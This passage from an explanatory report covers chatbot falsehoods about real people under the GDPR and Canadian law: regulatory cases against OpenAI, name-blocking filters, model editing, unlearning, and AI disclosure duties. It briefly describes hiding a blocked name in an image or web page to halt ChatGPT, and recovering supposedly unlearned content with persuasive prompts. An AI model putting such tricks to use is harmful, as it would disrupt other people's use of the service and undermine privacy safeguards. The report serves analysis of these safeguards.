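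On 11 April it agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. One was to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to have false information about themselves corrected, or to have their data deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction, but would accept requests by email or through an online form.

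In January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of several breaches, including a breach of the accuracy principle. OpenAI pointed to its warnings, including a pop-up that users had seen since the launch. It said nobody could make a language model 100% accurate, and cited a study in which ChatGPT hallucinated less than its main competitors. It also said it was improving accuracy to make ChatGPT more useful, not because people should rely on it as an accurate source of information. That distinction is hard to maintain, because greater accuracy makes a chatbot more useful mainly to people who rely on its answers.

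The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million in Decision 755 of 2 November 2024. Of this, €9 million was for failing to show that it had identified a legal basis for training, informing people poorly about how their data was used, and having no age checks. Another €5.68 million was for failing to run a public information campaign as the Garante had ordered in 2023, and €320,000 was for not reporting a data leak to it. The Garante also required a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

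None of the fine was for inaccuracy. The Garante cited the European taskforce's view that warnings do not release OpenAI from the accuracy principle, but it described the legal question as far from resolved and made no finding on accuracy. It classified the alleged inaccuracy as a continuing breach because ChatGPT was still producing false statements when the Irish regulator became the lead authority in February 2024, so it sent that part of the case to Ireland. It kept the breaches it considered complete before that date, such as the missed deadline for reporting the leak.

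### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

OpenAI challenged Decision 755 on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision on the first ground, that the Garante no longer had authority over the case, and did not rule on the other nine.

The dispute was about the breaches that the Garante had kept. The Garante argued that a case moves to a new lead authority only if the breach is continuing or repeated, citing a passage in Opinion 8/2019 that refers mainly to such breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". A company is more likely to open a European office during a long-running breach, but it can also do so while a regulator is still investigating one that has ended.

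The judge also had a practical objection to the Garante's approach. A court would have to decide what kind of breach had occurred before deciding which regulator could investigate it, and a single investigation might be divided between several regulators, as had happened here. The judge therefore used the date of the final decision as the test. The Garante issued its decision almost nine months after Ireland became the lead authority, so it should have handed over the entire case.

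The judge never considered whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training or had informed people properly. Accuracy was not among the disputed breaches, because the Garante had made no finding about it. The day after the ruling, before the court had published its reasons, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) incorrectly stated that the ruling overturned the substance of the Garante's decision.

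Christakis and the Italian lawyer Giulio Monga, whose analysis PPC Land (2026) summarises, have criticised the judgment. They point out that the court took the case away from the Garante without establishing that the Irish regulator can punish conduct that ended before February 2024. If it can't, there may be nobody who can. They also warn that other companies could launch a product in Europe without an office there, then open one in a country of their choice before any investigation ends.

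Their concern is most serious for the unreported leak, because OpenAI's deadline for reporting it passed on 23 March 2023, the day before its Irish subsidiary was created. The accuracy allegation is less likely to fall into this gap, because the Garante and the court agree that the lead authority should handle continuing breaches. As of June 2026, according to PPC Land, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation.

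### The wrong date of birth

noyb's first complaint about a ChatGPT hallucination, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. The complaint called the person affected only a "public figure", but noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to a reporter that it was him, according to Fortune's *meta archnemesis turns his attention to openai hallucinations* (2024).

Schrems wanted OpenAI to correct or erase the false date. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) recounts that OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block data in answers to certain prompts. Fortune reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to disclose which data had led to the false date or where the data came from. The complaint therefore concerns the right of access to one's data as well as accuracy.

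noyb asked the Austrian regulator to investigate how OpenAI processes data for its language models, make it comply with the GDPR and impose a fine, according to heise's *ChatGPT*. The error itself was almost harmless. This makes the complaint a useful test of whether OpenAI can breach the accuracy principle without damaging anyone's reputation.

The case has moved slowly, and noyb's public log of the proceedings, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, lists it as pending. According to the log, the Austrian regulator sent a notice about a settlement in July 2024, and noyb responded in August with procedural and substantive objections. In September the regulator took the view that the case was not for Austria alone. The Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit on 20 January 2025.

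### The complaint of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, complained about a much more damaging falsehood. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that two brothers, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said that Holmen was their father and that he was serving the maximum sentence of 21 years after being convicted of murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

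None of this was true, and nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does have three sons, and Trondheim is his home town. noyb (2025) also notes in the complaint that the age gap between the boys in the story was close to the real one.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply that did not address his case. On 20 March 2025, noyb took the matter to Norway's regulator, Datatilsynet. It asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model so that its answers about Holmen are accurate. It also asked the regulator to restrict the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

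By then ChatGPT searched the web when someone asked about a person, and it no longer repeated the story. noyb argues that this is not enough, because false data may remain inside the system and the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shares. The argument is strong if the model has stored the story in some form, but if the model generated the story from general patterns in crime reports, there may be no specific data to delete, although the false answer would have been just as harmful.

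noyb tried to prevent the case from going to Ireland. It argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was probably a formality, since a search on LinkedIn had found only 22 employees, mostly in sales and customer support. Decisions about the model, it said, came largely or entirely from the United States. It therefore complained only about the American company, OpenAI OpCo, and reserved the right to pursue the Irish one later.

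Despite these arguments, the case moved from Norway to Ireland. The Irish regulator had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025, according to noyb's case log for the complaint. In October 2026, Jansen confirmed in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the Irish regulator was handling the case.

### What has happened in Ireland and elsewhere?

The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), has thus taken on both noyb complaints, and the Garante sent its accuracy allegation there too. The DPC's publications in late 2026 give little indication of how it will decide. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized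 intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, describes the regulator's discussions with technology companies about those products and the training of AI models.

The Irish privacy regulator has intervened over AI training data. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, it persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with stronger safeguards. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training the chatbot Grok on such posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Neither case was about false statements in a chatbot's answers.

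noyb has little confidence in the Irish regulator and accuses it of protecting companies through inaction. PPC Land reports noyb's figure that only 0.6% of the fines Ireland has nominally imposed on large technology companies have reached the state. Part of the reason is that companies are appealing against fines worth billions, so the figure alone doesn't prove that the regulator is unwilling to act.

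In Poland, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his biography. France received at least five complaints about ChatGPT, and Spain and several German states opened investigations. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, none of these authorities had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. The Forum's author recalled that soon after the Italian fine, an official from another national regulator said a decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published very soon.

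The one-stop shop may partly explain this silence. The Rome court noted that other regulators, which it did not name, had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland after February 2024. It is therefore unclear from the judgment whether Olejnik's complaint has also moved there.

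## Can a false statement be corrected?

A provider can usually stop its chatbot from repeating a particular falsehood about someone. Changing the model so that it gives the true answer is much harder, and doing so can make other answers worse. Companies have therefore relied mostly on blocking false statements. Regulators, campaigners and the companies disagree about whether this counts as correcting them.

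### Rights designed for files

Article 16 of the GDPR requires a controller to rectify inaccurate personal data without undue delay when the person concerned asks. It also lets people have incomplete data completed, for instance with a supplementary statement. This could help someone if a chatbot mentions that they were charged with a crime but omits their acquittal. Article 17 requires erasure in certain situations, such as when the controller has processed the data unlawfully. Inaccuracy is not on that list, but the accuracy principle allows erasure as an alternative to rectification. Controllers typically have a month to act on an erasure request, as Staufer notes, and can extend that by two months.

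The right to erasure does not apply where processing the data is necessary for purposes such as freedom of expression and information, archiving in the public interest, research or legal claims, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

Under Canada's federal law, the individual must show that the information is wrong. The organisation must then correct it, delete it or add to it, and where appropriate send the amended version to third parties with access to the information. If they can't agree on a correction, the organisation must record the individual's objection. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Interpretation Bulletin* sets out these rules. Canadian privacy laws contain no explicit right to deletion, but people can withdraw their consent. The organisation should then delete the information unless it has another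 legal basis for keeping it.

The right to rectification presumes that someone can trace an error to a particular item, such as an entry in a customer file. Li and colleagues argue that this is rarely possible with generated text. A falsehood may come from a document in the training text, but correcting the document does not change a model that has already learned from it. The falsehood may be in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Or it may exist only in the answers, because the model makes it up each time.

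A false statement may also have spread beyond the system that generated it. Reuben Binns, a professor at Oxford, discovered that a website had quoted him on whether an AI-generated Hagrid could replace the late actor Robbie Coltrane in future Harry Potter films. He did not recall speaking to the site, which also gave his university as Cambridge. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, assume without proof that a chatbot wrote the quotation. If so, correcting the chatbot would not correct the website.

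### What OpenAI does with a request

OpenAI described its correction procedure to the four Canadian regulators that investigated ChatGPT. Anyone can ask for a correction through an online portal or by email, even without an account. OpenAI first checks that the information relates to the person asking. It then tries to get ChatGPT to repeat the statement, using details the person supplies, such as links to the conversation and an explanation of what is wrong.

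An attempt to reproduce a false answer can fail even when the problem is real, because the system picks words partly at random. Suppose a false accusation appears in one answer out of 50. Someone who asks ten times has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of never seeing it. A link to the original conversation is therefore important evidence, but the person described often doesn't have one because someone else asked the question.

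If the statement does appear, OpenAI decides case by case what to do, considering whether the person is a public figure and whether others share the name. It may try to fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the right answer. If fine-tuning is not feasible, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist. Filters then check both questions and answers against the list, and ChatGPT does not respond to questions about those details or display them. When OpenAI blocks someone's details in response to a request, it also removes those details from future training runs.

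During the investigation, OpenAI added two more measures. When a user asks about someone who has requested a correction, OpenAI can now nudge the model to search the web before answering. It can also block a single false detail about a public figure without blocking the accurate ones.

All four regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct information in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But they accepted that OpenAI could hardly guarantee that a known error would never recur, and that blocking "might indeed be the only viable alternative to correction". In the joint report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada considered this part of the complaint conditionally resolved once OpenAI added the nudge. Quebec's regulator also considered the complaint about individual rights conditionally resolved.

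The regulators found that the new measures leave one gap. OpenAI does not correct or block information if it cannot verify that the information relates to the person asking. For training data, it looks for a unique link such as an email address or telephone number. Someone with a common name may learn only that the name appears somewhere in the data. OpenAI gave the regulators no figures on how many requests fail at the verification step.

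A system is most likely to mix up a person's details with a stranger's when the person has a common name. A rule that the information must relate to the requester works badly for these errors, because part of the information relates to someone else. The federal office reasoned that information OpenAI cannot tie to one individual may not be that individual's personal information. That reasoning is sensible for a stray name on a scraped web page, but much less convincing when an answer gives a professor's degrees and then another man's prison sentence.

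### Blocking a name

A name filter is ordinary software outside the model. It compares text with a list and stops the answer when it finds a match. A provider can add a name in minutes without changing the model's weights, so the filter affects only answers that contain the name.

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same behaviour with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Users also found that ChatGPT refused to write the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Zittrain, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared the effect to the blue error screen in Windows (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

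OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed the block within days. It did not explain why the other names were blocked. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) suggests that the practice began with Hood. He had threatened to sue, and Ars Technica's reporters found his name blocked in mid-2023. Complaints about false answers probably explain some of the other blocks too, but the pattern is unclear. Turley said that he had never sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Mark Walters, a radio host who did sue, was not on the list.

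The episode showed several ways a name filter fails. Many people are called David Mayer, and none of them could use ChatGPT for anything that mentioned their own name. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used it to sort the class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, stopped a conversation by hiding the name in faint type in an image of a mathematical equation. A website owner could similarly prevent ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

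The filter also had no effect in OpenAI's programming interface, according to Ars Technica. Deployers use that interface to build their own products, so a deployer's chatbot could still give false answers about someone whose name OpenAI had blocked in ChatGPT.

A filter that matches only an exact name also misses descriptions, nicknames and misspellings. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, discovered in 2023 that ChatGPT was producing the false claim that he was dead. He asked OpenAI to erase his data, and it responded with what he took to be a filter on his name. A question about "the privacy campaigner who wrote about his own death in *The Register*" might still have produced the claim. Hanff considered the filter inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it apparently did not do.

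More sophisticated filters use a second model to recognise questions that are likely to produce personal data, however the user words them. The French privacy regulator, the CNIL, prefers general rules of this kind to blacklists of names, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. A general rule can protect people who have never complained, but a rule that blocks more answers also leaves more legitimate questions about people unanswered.

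### Editing a fact in the model

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it cannot remove one document's influence from a trained model. Each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence spreads through billions of weights, and nothing records which document changed which weight. This explains why OpenAI cannot undo its training on a particular article. It may still be possible to change a particular fact, because an editor only needs to find where the model recalls the fact, not where it learned it.

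Binns and Edwards describe a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues that changes a model's answer by editing its weights. The researchers first identify the layers that matter most when the model completes a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They treat the weights W of such a layer as a lookup table, where the input is a signal k representing the Eiffel Tower and the output is the product Wk, which carries facts about the tower. They then work out the output v that would make the model give the new answer, and calculate a small change to W so that Wk = v while the outputs for other subjects change as little as possible.

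The edit should still work when the question is reworded in some ways, so asking about the famous 300-metre wrought-iron lattice tower should also produce the new location. Meng and colleagues later reported inserting tens of thousands of facts into one model. However, any edit can affect other answers, and the method can insert false statements as well as true ones. For example, Binns and Edwards cite the statement "Marián Hossa plays baseball" from this research, though Hossa was an ice hockey player.

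Editing a model suits an error like a wrong birth date, which has one correct replacement, but an invented crime has no such replacement. An editor could insert the statement that Arve Hjalmar Holmen has never killed anyone, but the model might then falsely accuse him of fraud. Adding a few true facts could even make false answers more likely. Experiments by Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to answer when it recognizes a name, so an edit might make it recognize a private person's name without giving it the facts to answer most questions about them. Nobody appears to have tested this on people who have complained. A cautious provider would also train the model to decline questions about the person that go beyond the edited facts.

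### Making a model forget

The surest way to remove information from a model is to train a new one without the documents that contain it, but this is too expensive to do for each request. A cheaper method is to divide the training into segments and save the weights along the way. The developer can then return to a saved point and repeat only the part that used the unwanted document, but has to plan for this before training starts.

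Most research on unlearning therefore adjusts the finished model. The developer draws up a list of facts or documents to forget and another to keep. In a simple form of the technique, software changes the weights to minimise

L(keep) − λ × L(forget)

where L measures how badly the model predicts a set of texts, and λ sets how much weight forgetting has. The model gets worse at predicting the first list and, ideally, stays good at the second.

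Unlearning can fail when the forget list is incomplete. *Confess What You Know* (2026) varied how well the list matched what the model had learned. In one condition, the list contained only some of the learned facts that the model was supposed to forget. After 24 training steps, the model gave the listed facts a probability of 0.65 and the omitted ones 0.90, about the same as the 0.89 for facts it was meant to keep. So unlearning had only partly worked on the listed facts and had barely affected the related facts that were omitted. Answers about real authors, used to check for side effects, still overlapped closely with the reference answers, scoring 0.88 out of 1.

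In another condition, the researchers added facts that the model had never learned, and this damaged knowledge it was meant to keep. The formula for this form of unlearning helps explain why. It pushes on a word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. This value is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, so the push is strongest where the model has least to forget. *Confess What You Know* cites earlier work showing similar harm when developers repeatedly unlearn something a model has already partly forgotten.

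This is a problem for people whose convictions a model has invented. An accusation that never appeared in the training text, and that the model produces only occasionally, may be the kind of low-probability target that does the most damage. Staufer argues that developers should first measure which facts about a person a model has learned. His test uses sentence templates for 243 kinds of fact, including "convicted of". Such a test could help developers make a better forget list, but his study only measured what models had learned and did not try to remove it.

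*FAME* (2025) tested unlearning on fictional actors, which lets researchers control what a model has learned about each person. It compared several methods in two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, against a model retrained from scratch. The tests covered what the models remembered, what they should have kept, and their general knowledge. One method trained the model to give a particular kind of reply when asked about a person it was supposed to forget. This is more like a filter built into the weights than forgetting, but it may be more useful to someone facing invented accusations, because a model that has lost true facts about a person and still tries to answer has to make up more.

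Facts about real people may also be harder to remove from a model than fiction. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) compared unlearning of facts about real, named people with unlearning of the Harry Potter stories and found that the results differed. Persuasively worded questions can recover content that appears to have been removed, so a pass-or-fail test with direct questions understates what remains. The researchers propose estimating beforehand which content is likely to survive unlearning, but warn that attackers could use the same estimate.

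The number of requests could become a problem too. Google received about three million requests to remove links under the right to be forgotten in its first five years. Binns and Edwards expected a model's performance to suffer significantly if such requests reached the hundreds of thousands. Their estimate is a rough extrapolation from tests on documents rather than people. They thought unlearning might work best for people like Binns, whom a model can describe but who do not appear in too many documents. They also recommended handling requests in batches.

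### Sending the model to look it up

OpenAI's nudge gives the model better material to answer from without changing its weights. Of the available remedies, it comes closest to replacing a false answer with a true one. If a mayor has a current official biography, the model can use that instead of guessing, and the answer changes when the biography does. The user also gets links to check.

OpenAI went too far in telling the Canadian regulators that the nudge effectively addresses the risk of inaccurate answers. Binns and Edwards point out that retrieval is only as good as its sources, and the false claims about Ashley MacIsaac and Jeffery Battle appeared in systems that used web pages. A nudge to search for "Jeffery Battle" would not help separate him from his near-namesake, and might make the confusion more likely.

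Private individuals have a different problem, because a complaint can produce articles that link them to the false statement. Before Holmen complained, a search for his name would probably have found very little, and the model's answer would have had to reflect that. A search now finds articles about the murders he did not commit. A careful summary of those articles would clear him, but a summary can also get them wrong, as when Bing used Turley's denial as evidence against Turley.

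### Is a blocked statement a corrected one?

noyb thinks not. When Max Schrems asked OpenAI to correct his false birth date, the company said that it could only block data in answers to certain prompts. noyb objects that blocking hides false data from users while the company still processes them. On this view the breach would continue even if nobody saw the false date. In Holmen's case noyb argues that he can't be sure the story has gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

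A leaflet on the website of BLM, Bavaria's media regulator, supports part of this argument. It says that suppressing an output with a filter is not erasure under Article 17, because the data remain available to the model, though avoiding certain outputs can still help. It also says companies should be able to correct inaccurate data, for example by further training.

BVDW (2025), an association of German digital businesses, takes the opposite view. It argues that nobody can delete or correct data inside a language model after training, because the model has no editable records, and that suppressing specific outputs protects people effectively. Research on editing and unlearning shows that the first claim is too absolute, although neither technique is yet dependable enough to promise to everyone who asks. The Hamburg regulator reaches a similar result to BVDW. In its view, models store no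 personal data, so people's rights apply only to a system's inputs and outputs.

*Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, from the French regulator CNIL, extends those rights to training data and to any model that is not anonymous. PPC Land reports that the CNIL expects developers to retrain periodically, which lets them handle many requests at once, and to give users the updated model. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts robust filters. Binns and Edwards also favour weighing the harm a falsehood does against the burden of removing it.

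If the model has stored a falsehood, noyb has good reason to distrust blocking, because a reworded question or a deployer's product could still lead the model to repeat it. If the model generates a different falsehood each time, a reliable block prevents the false data from being created. But a block is reliable only if it covers every product that uses the model, which OpenAI's name filter did not do in 2024.

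Even a perfect block does not rectify a false statement in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't replace the statement with a true one. Microsoft did slightly better for Martin Bernklau when it added a reply that described the error and cleared him. That reply resembles the supplementary statement in Article 16, but it mentions the accusations to everyone who asks about him.

BVDW compares blocking with the right to be forgotten in search engines, where Google removes a link but the page stays online. This comparison helps the industry less than it seems to, because Google removes only specific links from the results for a person's name. A name filter is more like returning an empty page for that name, including for everyone else who shares it. While ChatGPT blocked the name "Brian Hood", users could not learn from it that he was the whistleblower.

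If politicians could have their names blocked on request, the public would also lose information about them. OpenAI says it may refuse to remove information about public figures, whom it identifies mainly by whether they have a Wikipedia page, and that it leans towards keeping information about their public persona. The Canadian regulators did not have enough evidence to judge how well this works.

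Blocking individual false claims is a better compromise, but the filter has to recognise them in any wording without also blocking true statements. The true and false accounts of Hood both involve bribery, Securency and a criminal investigation, so a filter that blocked every answer linking his name with bribery would also block the account that clears him. To tell the two accounts apart, the filter would have to identify who paid the bribes and who reported them, which ChatGPT originally got wrong.

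## How should known limitations be disclosed?

Correcting or blocking a false statement helps only once someone has noticed it. A provider can also tell people beforehand what its system tends to get wrong. As of December 2026, EU law requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, but not to tell them how often it is wrong about people. Experiments suggest that users accept fewer wrong answers when those answers express doubt in the right words. General warnings seem to do less to help users tell good answers from bad ones.

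### What users, deployers and regulators need

Users need to know which parts of the answer in front of them may be wrong, such as a claim for which the system found no source or a name that could belong to someone else. Someone choosing a doctor has little use for an average score over thousands of test questions, because it does not show which sentence to doubt.

A deployer needs those averages because it is choosing a model that will give thousands of answers. It needs error rates for its own type of task and language, with and without web search, and the share of questions the model declines. It also needs to know which safeguards come with the model. For example, a company that built a product on OpenAI's API in 2024 would have wanted to know that ChatGPT's name filter did not apply there.

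Regulators need the evidence behind the figures, including the test questions, the number of items, the marking rules and the complaints the provider has received. Without this evidence, they cannot judge whether a provider took reasonable steps.

### The Canadian principles

Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy authorities ask developers of generative AI to tell the organisations that use their systems about known weaknesses. The request is in the openness and accuracy sections of *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (OIPC BC), a set of nine principles that the authorities launched jointly on 7 December 2023 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Canadian privacy regulators launch principles for responsible development and use*, 2023).

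Developers should disclose any known problems with the accuracy of outputs. The authorities give three examples: training data that stop at a certain date, data from a single unrepresentative source, and uses or inputs that tend to produce inaccurate answers. Volokh's request for at least five cases of harassment by professors is an example of the third. A provider that knows its model invents cases to reach a requested number could tell deployers, who could then reword or refuse such requests.

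Deployers should assess how the disclosed limitations affect their own use. If the developer has disclosed nothing and the information is not available elsewhere, deployers should consider whether the use is still appropriate, or even lawful. This gives developers a commercial reason to disclose limitations, since a careful customer would see non-disclosure as a reason to buy from someone else.

The principles call for much less disclosure to the public. An organisation that runs a public chatbot should tell users that it is a generative AI tool and explain the privacy risks and how to reduce them, for example by not entering unnecessary personal information. This helps protect the user's own information but does not help the user judge what the chatbot writes about someone else.

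The openness principle also covers the person described. An organisation that uses generative AI in a decision should tell those affected, and explain the safeguards and how they can challenge the result. For example, a doctor rejected for a job after the employer consulted a chatbot would at least learn that the chatbot was used in the decision.

The principles do not bind the regulators in any particular investigation, but the regulators note that privacy law already requires many of the steps. Four of them faulted OpenAI in their 2026 findings on ChatGPT for not telling users how inaccurate its information about people might be.

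### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is a separate law from the GDPR, and its disclosure duties apply to different companies from different dates. In July 2026, the EU postponed some of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Provision | Who receives the information | What they receive | Does it apply in December 2026? |
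|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 15 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Accuracy levels, how the provider measured them, and known circumstances that affect them | No. It applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| Article 50(1) | People who interact with an AI system | The fact that it is an AI | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Anyone with suitable detection software | A machine-readable mark on AI-generated content | Yes. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 |
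| Article 53 | Companies building on a general-purpose model, and authorities on request | Technical documentation | Yes, since 2 August 2025 |

The postponed duties for high-risk systems come closest to giving deployers what they need. A system's instructions must contain "the level of accuracy, including its metrics" and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people. The system itself must also be appropriately accurate, according to the Commission's *Article 15* page.

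High-risk systems include tools intended for recruitment or for assessing creditworthiness. If a provider of recruitment software knows that its tool confuses applicants who share a name, it should disclose this in the instructions, but those go to the employer, not the applicant. A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because someone asks it about a neighbour.

The European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Its transitional rule may matter as much as the delay, because the duties will cover a system already on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 and left largely unchanged could therefore remain exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

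### Telling people they face an AI

The duty in Article 50(1) is narrower than its purpose. The European Commission explains in its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) that the duty should help people avoid relying too much on a system and adjust their trust in its content. However, the notice only has to tell people that the other party is not human. One of the Commission's examples, "You are interacting with an AI system", does not mention errors.

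The Commission is stricter about where the notice appears. A provider cannot rely on its terms and conditions alone, or on a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs". The Commission recommends a label near the box where users type or read. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including health, legal and financial advice. Like the first notice, these reminders tell users that the system is AI. A provider needs no notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

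AI summaries in search engines are harder to classify. The European Commission counts a single question with a single reply as an interaction, but excludes AI search that retrieves information without generating or changing content. Google's AI Overviews generate text, so the exclusion does not seem to apply to them.

### Documentation for companies and authorities

The European Commission's *Article 53* page includes two duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The provider must keep its evaluation results and give them to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request. It must also give downstream providers, the AI Act's term for companies that build the model into their own systems, enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A bank that builds a customer assistant on an OpenAI model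 would normally be a downstream provider.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of that information, including the model's intended tasks, usage policies, release date, size, input formats, licence and training data. It does not list error rates. The list is only a minimum, though a provider might argue that completing it is enough. But a company can hardly understand a model's limitations if the provider conceals a failure it has measured. If the duty therefore extends beyond the list, a provider that knows its model is much worse on biographies than on other subjects already has to tell the bank.

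Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories promise to keep their documentation up to date and to pass the relevant parts to downstream providers, and to the AI Office on request (ETO AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's standard form marks which of these recipients each item is for. The public is not one of them, and the only document that providers must publish is a summary of the training content, which readers cannot use to work out how often the model is wrong.

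Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models but only from 2027 for existing ones. The July 2026 regulation also lets the AI Office order companies it supervises to explain their AI systems, give it access to them and preserve documents.

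Even once all its postponed duties apply, the AI Act will not require the provider of an ordinary chatbot to measure how often the chatbot is wrong about people, publish the result, or mark a doubtful claim beside the answer. The Canadian principles do not include such notices to users either. The British regulator, the ICO, came closer in its 2024 consultation. It expected developers to explain the limits on accuracy to end users as well as deployers, and suggested labelling outputs as "not factually accurate" or attaching confidence scores based on a comparison with reliable sources.

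### How much can a reader learn from a warning?

A notice that appears under every answer cannot help readers tell true answers from false ones, because it appears under both. At most, it can correct readers who thought the system was never wrong.

A selective warning can be more useful than one attached to every answer because it helps readers with limited time choose which answers to check. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers about people, of which 100 are false, and attaches a warning to 60 of the false answers and 90 of the true ones. Of the 150 answers with a warning, 40% are false, compared with about 5% of the 850 without one.

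If an overcautious provider has the system warn about 90 of the false answers and 720 of the true ones, only 11% of the warnings point to an error. That is barely above the 10% error rate a reader would have assumed without any warning, and most readers would soon stop looking at the warnings. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and wants notices to be proportionate for that reason. Fatigue is therefore a good argument against constant warnings, but a much weaker one against rare warnings that are usually justified.

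Putting warnings on only some answers can also mislead readers. In the example, 40 false answers carry no warning, and readers may take this as a sign that someone has checked them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false news headlines carried warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate.

### Experiments on expressed doubt

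Kim, Liao and colleagues tested different ways of expressing uncertainty in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). In their preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions with or without the help of a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with its answers less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

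A careful writer might prefer the impersonal version, so the difference is surprising. It suggests that providers should test a warning on users before relying on it, as the ICO also recommends.

Expressions of doubt help most when they accompany the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied this in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). Participants read a model's answers and explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers measured how far these judgements differed from the model's internal confidence, and how much worse participants were than the model at separating right answers from wrong ones.

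With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. So a model can contain useful information about its own reliability that its normal prose doesn't convey. Li and colleagues also cite research showing that how a model expresses itself hardly reflects its internal workings, and that its confident tone can mislead even experts.

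The finding about length is worrying for biographies. A false profile that names a medical school, a graduation year and a prize will probably seem more reliable than a single false sentence, even though it contains more claims that could be wrong.

General interventions have produced less encouraging results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson recruited 400 people to solve logic problems from a law school admission test and to estimate quantities in images. Participants answered once, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. The researchers tried three ways of presenting the advice, including one with a disclaimer. These interventions reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally did not make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. In some conditions, people who had wrongly accepted or rejected the advice became more confident.

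These experiments used questions with known answers, and none tested biographies of real people. They also measured whether users got their own answers right. Users have less reason to be careful with claims about a stranger, because the stranger suffers if the claims are false, so warnings may help less with such claims.

### Do source links help?

Links let a user check a claim, but they can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations reported less trust. This matters in practice because more than half of the AI Overviews that Oumi examined gave the correct answer but included a claim that the cited passages did not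 support.

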